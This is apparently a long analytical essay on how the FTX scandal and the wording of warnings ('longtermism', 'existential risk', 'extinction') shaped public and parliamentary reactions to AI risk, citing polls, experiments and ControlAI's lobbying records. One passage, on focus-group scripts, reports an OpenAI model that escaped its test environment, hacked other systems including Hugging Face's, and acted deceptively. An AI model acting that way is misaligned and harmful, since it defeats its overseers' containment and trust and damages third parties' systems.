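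The average drop was only half a point because most people's scores didn't change. Among the 951 people with a score for both dates, 53% stayed the same, 43% went down and 4% went up. Two-thirds of those who went down dropped by a single point. One reader argued that the fall was still large, since anyone who rates a community at 3 out of 10 has probably left it and won't answer its surveys. People who quit over FTX are missing from the data for the same reason.

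Members lost more faith in institutions than in ideas:

| Reaction to the FTX crisis | Agreed |
|---|---|
| It raised concerns about EA's central organizations | 58% |
| It raised concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| I am less likely to associate myself with EA publicly | 38% |
| I have substantially lost trust in EA leaders or public figures | 31% |
| It raised concerns about EA's principles or philosophy | 25% |

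More people became reluctant to associate with EA in public than came to doubt its principles, so at least some still believed in the philosophy but were less willing to be seen with the label. Critics who allege a rebrand suspect this. But people commonly distance themselves from a group when another member commits a crime, and they can do so without planning to deceive anybody.

The figure suggests how FTX could have changed organizations' vocabulary without changing public opinion. Staff who were embarrassed by the label may have assumed that outsiders felt the same, and so picked new names. The survey can't confirm this, because its questions were about individuals rather than the names of programs, and about EA rather than longtermism. People who gave more priority to longtermist causes were also less inclined than others to distance themselves from EA.

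Some effective altruists had doubts about longtermism that had nothing to do with its image. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* described the effective altruists in its sample as lukewarm about longtermism. The researchers had asked them whether they welcomed the movement's shift towards longtermist causes and whether those causes should be its main focus. An organization may stop calling itself longtermist simply because its staff never fully agreed with the idea.

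Some responded to the surveys by avoiding the name, but a commenter on a later Pulse report wrote that the low awareness figures had led their group to commission similar research in the Netherlands and spend more on making EA known. Promoting the name is as reasonable a response to low awareness as dropping it.

### Fear of AI in 2026

Few Americans knew the movement, but many shared its best-known fear. A Politico poll, conducted online by Public First on September 13–15, 2026, asked 2,064 adults about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate, a total of 63%. Another 22% saw very little risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac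 University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Those totals combine people who expect a disaster with people who merely don't rule one out. A poll for The Argument, a magazine, asked for a firmer commitment when it surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Just 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, as reported by Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The answers form a rough scale:

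| What people said about AI and human survival | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction is "almost certain" | 17% | Politico |
| Extinction is likely | 27% | The Argument |
| The risk is at least significant | 37% | Politico |
| The risk is at least moderate | 63% | Politico |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | Quinnipiac |

Some of the difference may also be a temporary reaction to the headlines, since Jain's poll came before the alarming news of September, while Politico's came within days of Jacob Coxon's warning and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. The phrase "almost certain" is ambiguous too, because someone may be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting it to happen.

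CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported another poll that autumn, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. An October AP-NORC poll, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found little confidence in either party to manage the technology.

The pollsters described the danger in everyday words such as "destroy humanity" and "human survival". Their results show that many people take the idea of extinction seriously, but they do not show how people would react to the term "existential risk". Experiments that vary the wording could test that.

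Roughly calculated, EA's reputation could have had little direct effect on these totals. If 2% of adults knew EA (the top of the permissive estimate for 2025) and 28% of them disliked it (the top of that range), about 0.6% of adults disliked EA. Even if all of them dismissed warnings about AI purely because of EA, this would have lowered Politico's 63% by just over half a point, well within the poll's margin of error of 2.2 points. The association with EA could still have had an indirect effect through journalists or politicians who shape what everyone else hears. The 2% figure may also be too low after the campaign of September 2026.

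People also seem able to worry about human extinction without trusting the AI leaders who warn of it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have been both distrustful and concerned. Distrust may even add to the fear, because a dangerous machine is more alarming when people don't trust those who control it. In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

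YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a rough test of whether the critics changed public opinion. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. The TESCREAL critique came mainly from the left, yet concern grew among liberals in the years it circulated. Concern might have grown faster without the critique. The lack of growth among conservatives could reflect the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI. It can't be mainly a result of the campaign against EA, because that had only just begun.

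In Politico's poll, most voters on both sides saw at least a moderate risk from AI, including 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters. Officials who called the danger a foreign philosophy therefore disagreed with most of their own voters about whether it existed. The gap was slightly wider on pausing development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported.

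Most voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely did not make AI a priority. Only 6% of all the voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Another 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly two-thirds of those who ranked AI in their top two did not think extinction likely, and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

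The first round of Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* had found a similar pattern in 2024, when it asked Americans to rate ten causes by importance. Cancer research and mental health came first, and existential risk and AI risk landed in the bottom half, although people rated nearly every cause much closer to "extremely important" than to "not at all important". Pandemic preparedness and farmed animal welfare also landed in the bottom half, so it is hard to attribute existential risk's low position to the phrase itself. People also saw a short description of each cause, and different descriptions might have changed the ratings.

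The same survey presented several views of AI, and respondents agreed most with the one that AI could seriously endanger humanity and warrants research, regulation or even a pause. They also supported the view that biased algorithms and threats to privacy deserve more attention than speculative harms. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres worry that talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms, but these answers show little sign of that. In 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% of adults worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents.

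### Officials, journalists and donors

If 50,000 of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States influence legislation as lawmakers, congressional staff, senior officials or policy reporters, a random sample of 5,600 adults would include about one of them on average. When asked why they hadn't surveyed people in policy or technology, the *Pulse 2024* researchers said this would need a separate study, which they would gladly run if someone funded it. They also argued that public opinion matters to elites, because broad opposition may prevent officials from acting on an idea they like.

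Graduates of prestigious universities are the nearest thing to an elite sample in Pulse. Elsey found that people who had attended one of 25 institutions, including the 20 top-ranked American universities, Oxford and Cambridge, were significantly more likely to know of EA than other people who had gone to university. Separate Rethink Priorities work on elite American campuses suggested that awareness there could average over 10%, roughly ten times the national figure. Many officials, journalists and donors went to these universities, so the argument that hardly anyone has heard of EA is much weaker for those groups.

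Greater awareness means that more people in these circles could connect EA with FTX. Pulse found lower ratings among people who knew of both, though greater awareness doesn't necessarily mean greater hostility. A commenter on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* guessed that technology workers, machine learning researchers and academics might think much worse of EA than either its members or the general public. Someone replied that a survey of these groups would be useful, but that they knew of no plans for one.

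The same 2023 review collected anecdotes about major donors from people who raised money for EA organizations. A couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding work to build the movement, a few gave more to make up for the loss of FTX's money, and most hadn't changed. One organization reported more interest, possibly because longtermist causes had become better known. The review's best guess was that fundraising had hardly suffered for particular causes and had suffered mildly to moderately for the EA community. Fundraisers have reason to sound optimistic, and donors who had quietly lost interest may not have explained why.

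## Experiments that test the words themselves

Effective altruists argued for years about which words to use in public, with almost no data on how people reacted to those words. Rethink Priorities, which also runs the Pulse surveys, offered to collect some in a funding appeal on Manifund, *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*. It raised the money from donors there and from Open Philanthropy, and in November 2024 it published three pilot studies, two of Americans and one of Britons.

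By then Open Philanthropy and Longview had dropped "longtermism" from the names of a team and a fund, so these results can't have prompted the changes, though unpublished results might have. According to the appeal on Manifund, more than 80% of the research team's projects were private commissions, the team had tested names for organizations, and its clients included Open Philanthropy and Longview.

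### One description under two names

Rethink Priorities asked about 2,100 American adults to rate terms connected with effective altruism on a seven-point scale, from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". It randomly assigned 690 people to see only the terms, 696 to see only a short description of each idea, and 710 to see both. Comparing these groups can show whether people dislike the name or the idea. If people like a description but rate it lower when the name appears beside it, the problem is the name. A new name is unlikely to help if they don't much like the description by itself.

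"Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" offer the cleanest comparison, because Rethink Priorities gave them the same description: a field that tries to reduce risks from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and dangerous technologies that "place civilization at risk". People who saw names with descriptions were randomly shown one of these two names, never both, so any difference in the ratings that is too large to be luck must come from the name. The shared description makes this a test of the words, though a philosopher might object that the two terms don't mean the same thing.

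Shown without a description, "global catastrophic risk reduction" did well, rating just below "effective giving" and "high impact giving". The written conclusions recommend it as relatively well liked but do not claim that it beat "existential risk reduction". The study could easily have missed a modest difference, because at most about 355 people saw each name with the description. If the standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.3 points, groups of that size would reliably reveal only a gap of roughly 0.3 points or more. The direct claim that "global catastrophic risk" is the better name comes from MacAskill's 2022 comment under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, which included no figures.

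Most of the terms did worse alone than with an explanation, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, probably without knowing what the terms meant. "Effective giving" and "high impact giving" were exceptions, as was "positive action", a vaguely pleasant phrase that the researchers included as a benchmark.

"Longtermism" did badly whether people saw the name, the description or both. People chose it most often as their least favorite item and least often as their favorite. Americans preferred the term "existential risk reduction" alone to "longtermism" by a statistically significant margin. This fits the Legal Priorities Project's 2023 decision to talk more about existential risk and less about longtermism.

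### Descriptions that mention extinction

Rethink Priorities also showed about 1,400 American adults descriptions of eight causes without naming the causes. Each person saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause, so about 700 people rated each version. The moderate description of work on AI risk was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The more controversial one described the work as preventing possible threats from AI "which could threaten the extinction of humanity".

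People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The difference was large for factory farming and digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems are conscious) but negligible for climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities put AI in neither group.

Only the AI and pandemic descriptions mentioned the end of humanity, so the test of such language was small. People liked the idea of preventing man-made diseases that might destroy humanity about as much as the idea of strengthening health systems, which suggests that mentioning extinction does not always put people off. The researchers suspected that COVID-19 had made such a warning sound less alarmist. For AI, only the moderate description named a remedy (research and regulation), so people who preferred it may have been reassured by the remedy rather than put off by the mention of extinction in the other.

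### What Britons preferred

In the British study, about 1,200 adults rated seven ideas, each with a name and a description. In a reply to a reader, Rethink Priorities gave four of the average ratings, along with estimates of how often people would rate AI safety above each of the others:

| Idea | Average rating (1–7) | Would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
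| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Pandemic preparedness scored about as well as the top two, while effective altruism and climate change action scored about as well as effective giving. Global catastrophic risk reduction was also the subject people most wanted to learn more about, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last.

Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would choose "effective giving" over "longtermism" if they had to pick one. The researchers inferred this from participants' ratings of each item and didn't ask anyone to make the choice. On the statistic they used, 50% would mean that neither item had an advantage. The average Briton still liked longtermism slightly, rating it above the scale's midpoint of 4, but liked everything else on the list more.

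The survey probably exaggerated the difference, because everyone rated a list of all seven ideas and could compare an abstract view about the distant future with protection against pandemics. Someone who sees "longtermism" on a charity's website has no such list to compare it with. The researchers acknowledged that estimating how many people a name would attract or put off requires showing each person only one name.

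The high rating for AI safety also needs careful interpretation. *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?*, a forecasting question for the study, shows that the study used the moderate description of AI safety from the American study. Hardly anyone opposes making AI safe, so the rating is weak evidence of how Britons would react to a warning that AI might kill them.

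That question was one of six that Rethink Priorities posted on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, before it published the results. The forecasters got four of the six wrong. They correctly predicted that Americans would prefer "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "existential security". But they wrongly expected Britons to prefer effective altruism over global catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving over both AI safety and pandemic preparedness. They also wrongly expected Britons to be more interested in learning about pandemic preparedness than AI safety.

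The forecasters were never very confident, giving their favored answers chances of 62% to 72%. If those chances had been accurate, they should have expected about four right answers, but they got two. All four mistakes concerned the same British sample, so they are closer to one misjudgment than to four separate ones. They are still a reason to distrust hunches about what the public will like, including those of people who choose new names for organizations.

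### An unpopular idea or a tainted word?

FTX could explain the low rating of "longtermism" only if many people knew the word and associated it with the fraud. In the British study, it scored 0.90 points below "effective giving", which scored 5.65. Even if everyone who made the association lowered their rating of longtermism from 5.65 to 1, the lowest possible, they would have to make up about 19% of the sample to account for the gap (0.90 ÷ 4.65). In the United States, only 5% of adults claimed to have heard of the word, so the share who know it would have to be about four times as high in Britain.

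Britons liked effective altruism about as much as action on climate change, which is more evidence against stigma. Bankman-Fried was publicly an effective altruist, so any taint should have affected that label at least as much as "longtermism".

Americans who read the description of longtermism without its name also rated it poorly. This is the strongest evidence that scandal didn't cause the low ratings, because these people never saw the word. A few may have recognized the idea, but too few people know it to affect the result. A Rethink Priorities researcher suggested more ordinary reasons for its unpopularity. The description was abstract and mentioned effects hundreds or thousands of years away, while the description of catastrophic risk listed concrete dangers. The name also ends in "-ism", which can make it sound like an ideology.

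Psychologists had found signs of the same problem three years before FTX collapsed. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. A large majority put them in that order. The researchers then asked this majority whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who chooses the latter difference thinks extinction is uniquely bad, presumably because it also destroys the future, and this view is close to the central idea of longtermism.

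| What people read | Britons who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes | 23% | 19% |
| Also a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Also a promise of an extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

So without a prompt, most people cared mainly about the deaths. In a separate American sample, people felt strongly that humanity should prevent its own extinction, averaging 6.01 on a seven-point scale. They shared the longtermists' goal but not their reason for it. This helps explain why people who dislike "longtermism" can still support "global catastrophic risk reduction", even when the same organizations do the work.

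The reminder in the table changed many people's responses with only a few sentences, so the long-term argument can be explained. Rethink Priorities described longtermism in only one sentence, and people might have responded more favorably to a better one.

The evidence about "existential risk" is thinner but also suggests an ordinary explanation. The tests MacAskill cited came before the collapse, so any disadvantage the phrase has probably predates the scandal. Many people also know the word "existential" only from philosophy. The public can dislike a phrase for reasons unrelated to its history. For example, according to an update on Manifund, when Rethink Priorities tested slogans for the Centre for Effective Altruism, those containing "doing good better" consistently did worse than the others, and a second experiment confirmed the result.

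None of this rules out stigma among officials and journalists, whom these samples hardly reached.

### Jobs and children before extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested warnings about AI instead of labels. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly.

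Jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. The scores are relative, and zero means that people picked a message as the best about as often as the worst. Existential risk scored below zero, but that does not mean its messages put people off or failed to move them, because one of the six themes has to come last even if all six are persuasive. The study also measured what people thought would make them act, rather than whether they signed anything.

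Three sentences are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and different ones might have changed that theme's place in the ranking. In the mental health theme, one message, in the voice of a person whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero.

In the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, existential risk was the worst or second-worst of six themes for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's summary overstates how uniform the result was by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics".

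The authors had an interest in the outcome, though not in playing down the danger. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI. Another works for the agency Blue State, and the fourth for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They hope that campaigns about jobs and children will create demand for safety tests, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. The result supports that strategy, and they openly explain the kind of tactical word choice that critics suspect advocates of making.

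Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, and when they encounter one, they defend their existing beliefs. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid self-improvement by AI seems unrealistic to them. They also engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, which is difficult with an unprecedented machine takeover.

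The last reason fits the results best. If reminders of death were the main obstacle, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed as badly, but they did better. In the team's focus groups, participants mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and those deaths made them care more. The team admits it has no direct experimental evidence that any of the three mechanisms operates with AI.

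### What warnings of extinction do to people

Other experiments have found that such warnings do change people's views. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, conducted in the first half of 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential threats from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another.

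These experiments mainly tested the charge, made by Gebru, Torres and others, that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. They found no consistent sign of it. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI's immediate harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the next, larger experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. In every group of that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

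This is good evidence about how a few headlines affect a reader, but it can't settle whether years of such headlines affect which problems newspapers cover or foundations fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction. Much of the TESCREAL complaint is about money, and a dollar granted for one problem isn't available for another, even if readers can worry about both. Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

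Hoes and Gilardi's findings are compatible with those of Trippenbach and his colleagues, because a headline can make extinction seem more plausible to people who would still rather sign a petition about their jobs than one about extinction.

An experiment on a different question gives the clearest sign that substance matters more than wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read articles that described AI systems either in human terms, such as "think" and "make decisions", or in more mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to their views. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, the researchers had another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms, including a comparison of AI's power with that of nuclear weapons, and this group's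 views shifted substantially.

Smaller studies also found that a direct argument can persuade people. In a pilot study Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

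*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked 89 people the same questions before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

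The book's title is the message that Trippenbach and his colleagues thought would make people defensive. But the people who chose to spend an evening hearing about the end of the world started out far more worried than the public. There was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a persuasive talk may change their minds again within a week.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested the damage that FTX is supposed to have done. To test it, researchers would have to give all participants the same warning about AI and vary only what participants learn about the person giving it. No published experiment seems to have varied whether that person had ties to effective altruism.

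The closest thing to an experiment on the words themselves is a set of focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophic risks believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

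For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident: an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. What people had dismissed as conjecture now seemed real to them, and many were horrified. The firm had also rewritten other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole change. Because the test compared famous speakers with an event, it also doesn't isolate the effect of a speaker's EA ties, and conservatives may distrust technology executives for many other reasons.

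The groups also supported six specific policies, such as mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate might therefore win support for a law from people who are not convinced by warnings of catastrophe.

A proper test would not be hard to design. One group could read a warning from an AI researcher with no affiliation mentioned. A second could read the same warning and learn that the researcher belongs to the effective altruism movement. A third could also learn that Bankman-Fried was once one of the movement's largest donors. If about 60% of the first group found the warning credible, detecting a drop of five percentage points would take roughly 1,500 people per group, or 4,500 in all, slightly fewer than took part in Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment.

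Most Americans could not have explained effective altruism in 2025, so researchers running that experiment would have to tell participants about the connection. The result would show how much an opponent could gain by publicizing it, as the Trump administration tried to do in September 2026, which is slightly different from the harm done so far. To measure that harm, researchers would need to run the test on congressional staff, officials and journalists, without reminding them who Bankman-Fried was.

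## What advocates report from speaking plainly or softening the message

Nobody has run that test on congressional staff, officials or journalists. The nearest substitute is what advocates reported after meeting such people. Advocates like to report success, and most of them tried only one message. But they reached people whom the surveys and experiments missed, and a few kept numerical records.

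### The statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, less than seven months after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, along with philosophers, economists, physicists and scientists who study pandemics.

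The Center for AI Safety chose the alarming word "extinction" deliberately. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble to the center's statement, which said that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the center hoped to open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

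The sentence left out almost everything else that people argue about, including probabilities, dates, remedies, future generations, longtermism and effective altruism (EA). It also used "extinction" instead of the broader "existential risk", though reporters soon blurred the two. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) told New York Times readers that the signers thought AI might one day be "an existential threat to humanity".

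Roose put the number of signers at more than 350. There seems to be no published count of signers without ties to EA, and the number would depend on what counts as a tie. Dario Amodei, who signed, had been close to the movement for years, while Hinton had never joined it. Altman is not known as an effective altruist, but OpenAI had taken a grant from Open Philanthropy, which might count as a tie under Torres's looser definition.

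Soon after the FTX scandal, hundreds of people with careers to protect signed a statement containing the word "extinction", so the scandal had evidently not made the word unusable among experts. The wording may still have deterred others, but there is no record of who declined to sign, and nobody offered a similar group a milder sentence for comparison.

### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks advocates are far too timid. In the 2025 MIRI essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urged people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He argues mainly that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and treat it as shameful, but are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious.

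Soares also warned against leading with lesser worries, because listeners can sense that the speaker's real concern is something else. He suspected that many advocates expect to feel uncomfortable saying something far from the consensus and confuse this with expecting it to go over badly. Effective altruists who hid the EA label after FTX may have made the same mistake.

Soares's argument mixes a speaker's manner with the message. Confidence may also help people who talk about cyberattacks be taken more seriously, and if so, the benefit has little to do with mentioning extinction. His own conversations can't separate the effects of the two, and people who agree to discuss AI danger with the head of MIRI are probably more open to it than most.

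In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader agreed that advocates shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious, since people listen better when they feel free to disagree. Others disputed Soares's remark that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance of danger is really small, because they knew of informed skeptics who put it at about 1%. The essay persuaded at least one of the site's curators, who wished they had been less cautious in stating their own views.

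Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky followed their own advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September. The book became a New York Times bestseller, so its title didn't stop people from paying attention, though sales can't show whether readers agreed.

Some of the resistance came from people who also worry about AI. William MacAskill reviewed the book and found it and its arguments disappointing, according to *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026). He has spent much of his career urging people to take existential risk seriously, so he is very unlikely to have objected to the subject, and a gentler title would not have answered his complaint about the arguments.

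### What happened in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has published the most detailed record of what happens when an advocate talks to legislators about extinction. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, had no contacts in Parliament when she began briefing them in late 2024. She asked them to support a short public statement that starts by repeating the 2023 warning and attributing it to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders. Supporters also agree that specialized AI is beneficial, that superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security", and that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

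Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. In the first of her two reports, García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, wrote that one in three of the lawmakers she had met did sign. The campaign passed 100 supporters that December, according to Friedman (2025), in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. The table combines these figures with later counts from García Martínez's second report, an outside assessment and the campaign's website:

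| Date | People met | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 UK parliamentarians | 1 in 3 of those met |
| December 2025 | – | More than 100 |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, 14 of them with staff only | More than 100 |
| May 5, 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 |
| August 2026 | More than 400 lawmakers in four countries | More than 125 in the UK, more than 30 in Canada |

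The August figures come from ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. Of the 125 supporters in May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. The other 32 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The people who predicted that nobody would sign were wrong. But García Martínez is less blunt than Soares would like advocates to be. She advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, she shows parliamentarians the 2023 statement and its signers, and explains who Hinton and Bengio are. If someone suspects the executives of hyping their products, she points out that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars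 in equity to do the same. She then explains in plain words how companies build AI systems, assuming no prior knowledge.

This makes signing easier. A supporter who doubts that AI will kill everyone can truthfully agree that eminent people have called the risk a global priority, and sign mainly for the sake of regulation or national security. ControlAI describes the supporters in different ways. García Martínez wrote that they acknowledged the concern about extinction, whereas *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) described more than 110 lawmakers "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat". Both descriptions fit the text they signed, so we can't tell from the count which part persuaded them.

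García Martínez's list of obstacles is more informative about the effect of FTX. Most parliamentarians had used chatbots only for basic tasks, and a staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Some thought regulating AI was hopeless because governments had failed to control social media. One assumed a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. She doesn't list Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism or longtermism among the obstacles, which is fairly good evidence that the association seldom came up in Westminster. Some parliamentarians may still have held it against her, because they are usually too polite to voice that kind of distrust, as she notes, and could have ignored her emails.

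### What else could have produced the signatures

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, then sent cold emails, which many legislators never answered. The legislators she met were therefore not a random sample, and those who accepted a 45-minute briefing were presumably more curious about AI than those who didn't.

García Martínez's success rate also rose while the statement stayed the same. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* puts it at about 48.5% by May 2026, up from one in three a year earlier. The two rates may not use the same definition, but if the rise is real, something other than the wording must explain it. García Martínez credits much of the growth to the example set by earlier supporters. She found the first ten the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, who felt safer because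 people they trusted had already joined.

A rough calculation supports her account. If 48.5% of 160 meetings produced a supporter, briefings won over about 78 of the 125, and the other 47 or so must have signed without being persuaded in one. lgonza attributes only about 5 to 10 supporters to emails from constituents. Many of the rest may have followed a colleague, and the names already on the list may have mattered more to them than the word "extinction".

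Two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, wrote that assessment and disclosed the conflict of interest. They compared the campaign with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to gain 246 parliamentarians. However, the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership in the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, almost twice as many MPs as ControlAI in less time. It also had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's early support. The comparisons are some evidence of ControlAI's skill, but they can't show whether its wording helped, because none of the other campaigns asked for the same thing in milder words.

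García Martínez acknowledges two other causes, the growing harm from deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. *One year of PauseAI UK*, from another group of campaigners, also attributes growing awareness of the risks to improving AI, and predicts that the number of people willing to act will rise with it.

The news became even harder to separate from the campaign in September 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). ControlAI published their letter on September 11. It came just after an Anthropic insider warned of human extinction (International Business Times UK, *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Some of the signers might not have signed if there had been less news about AI that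 month.

Winning signatures is also much easier than changing the law. The letter supported a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill. Bills of this kind rarely pass, and the government said this one was not the right approach.

Britain is also a rather favorable place to test whether the association with EA does harm, since its government has not campaigned against the movement. An American legislator who signed such a statement in September 2026 would have risked being told that the United States will never be "an effective altruist country", while a member of the House of Lords would not. By May 2026 ControlAI had briefed 18 members of the US Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, but lgonza's article gives no count of American supporters.

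### Security, control and other narrower terms

ControlAI's campaigners also use softer language. The September letter called superintelligence a "national and international security threat", and Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, has led a ControlAI campaign for politicians to recognize AI as one, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). Governments are used to dealing with security, and ministers have a duty to prevent attacks on the power grid whether or not they have an opinion about human extinction.

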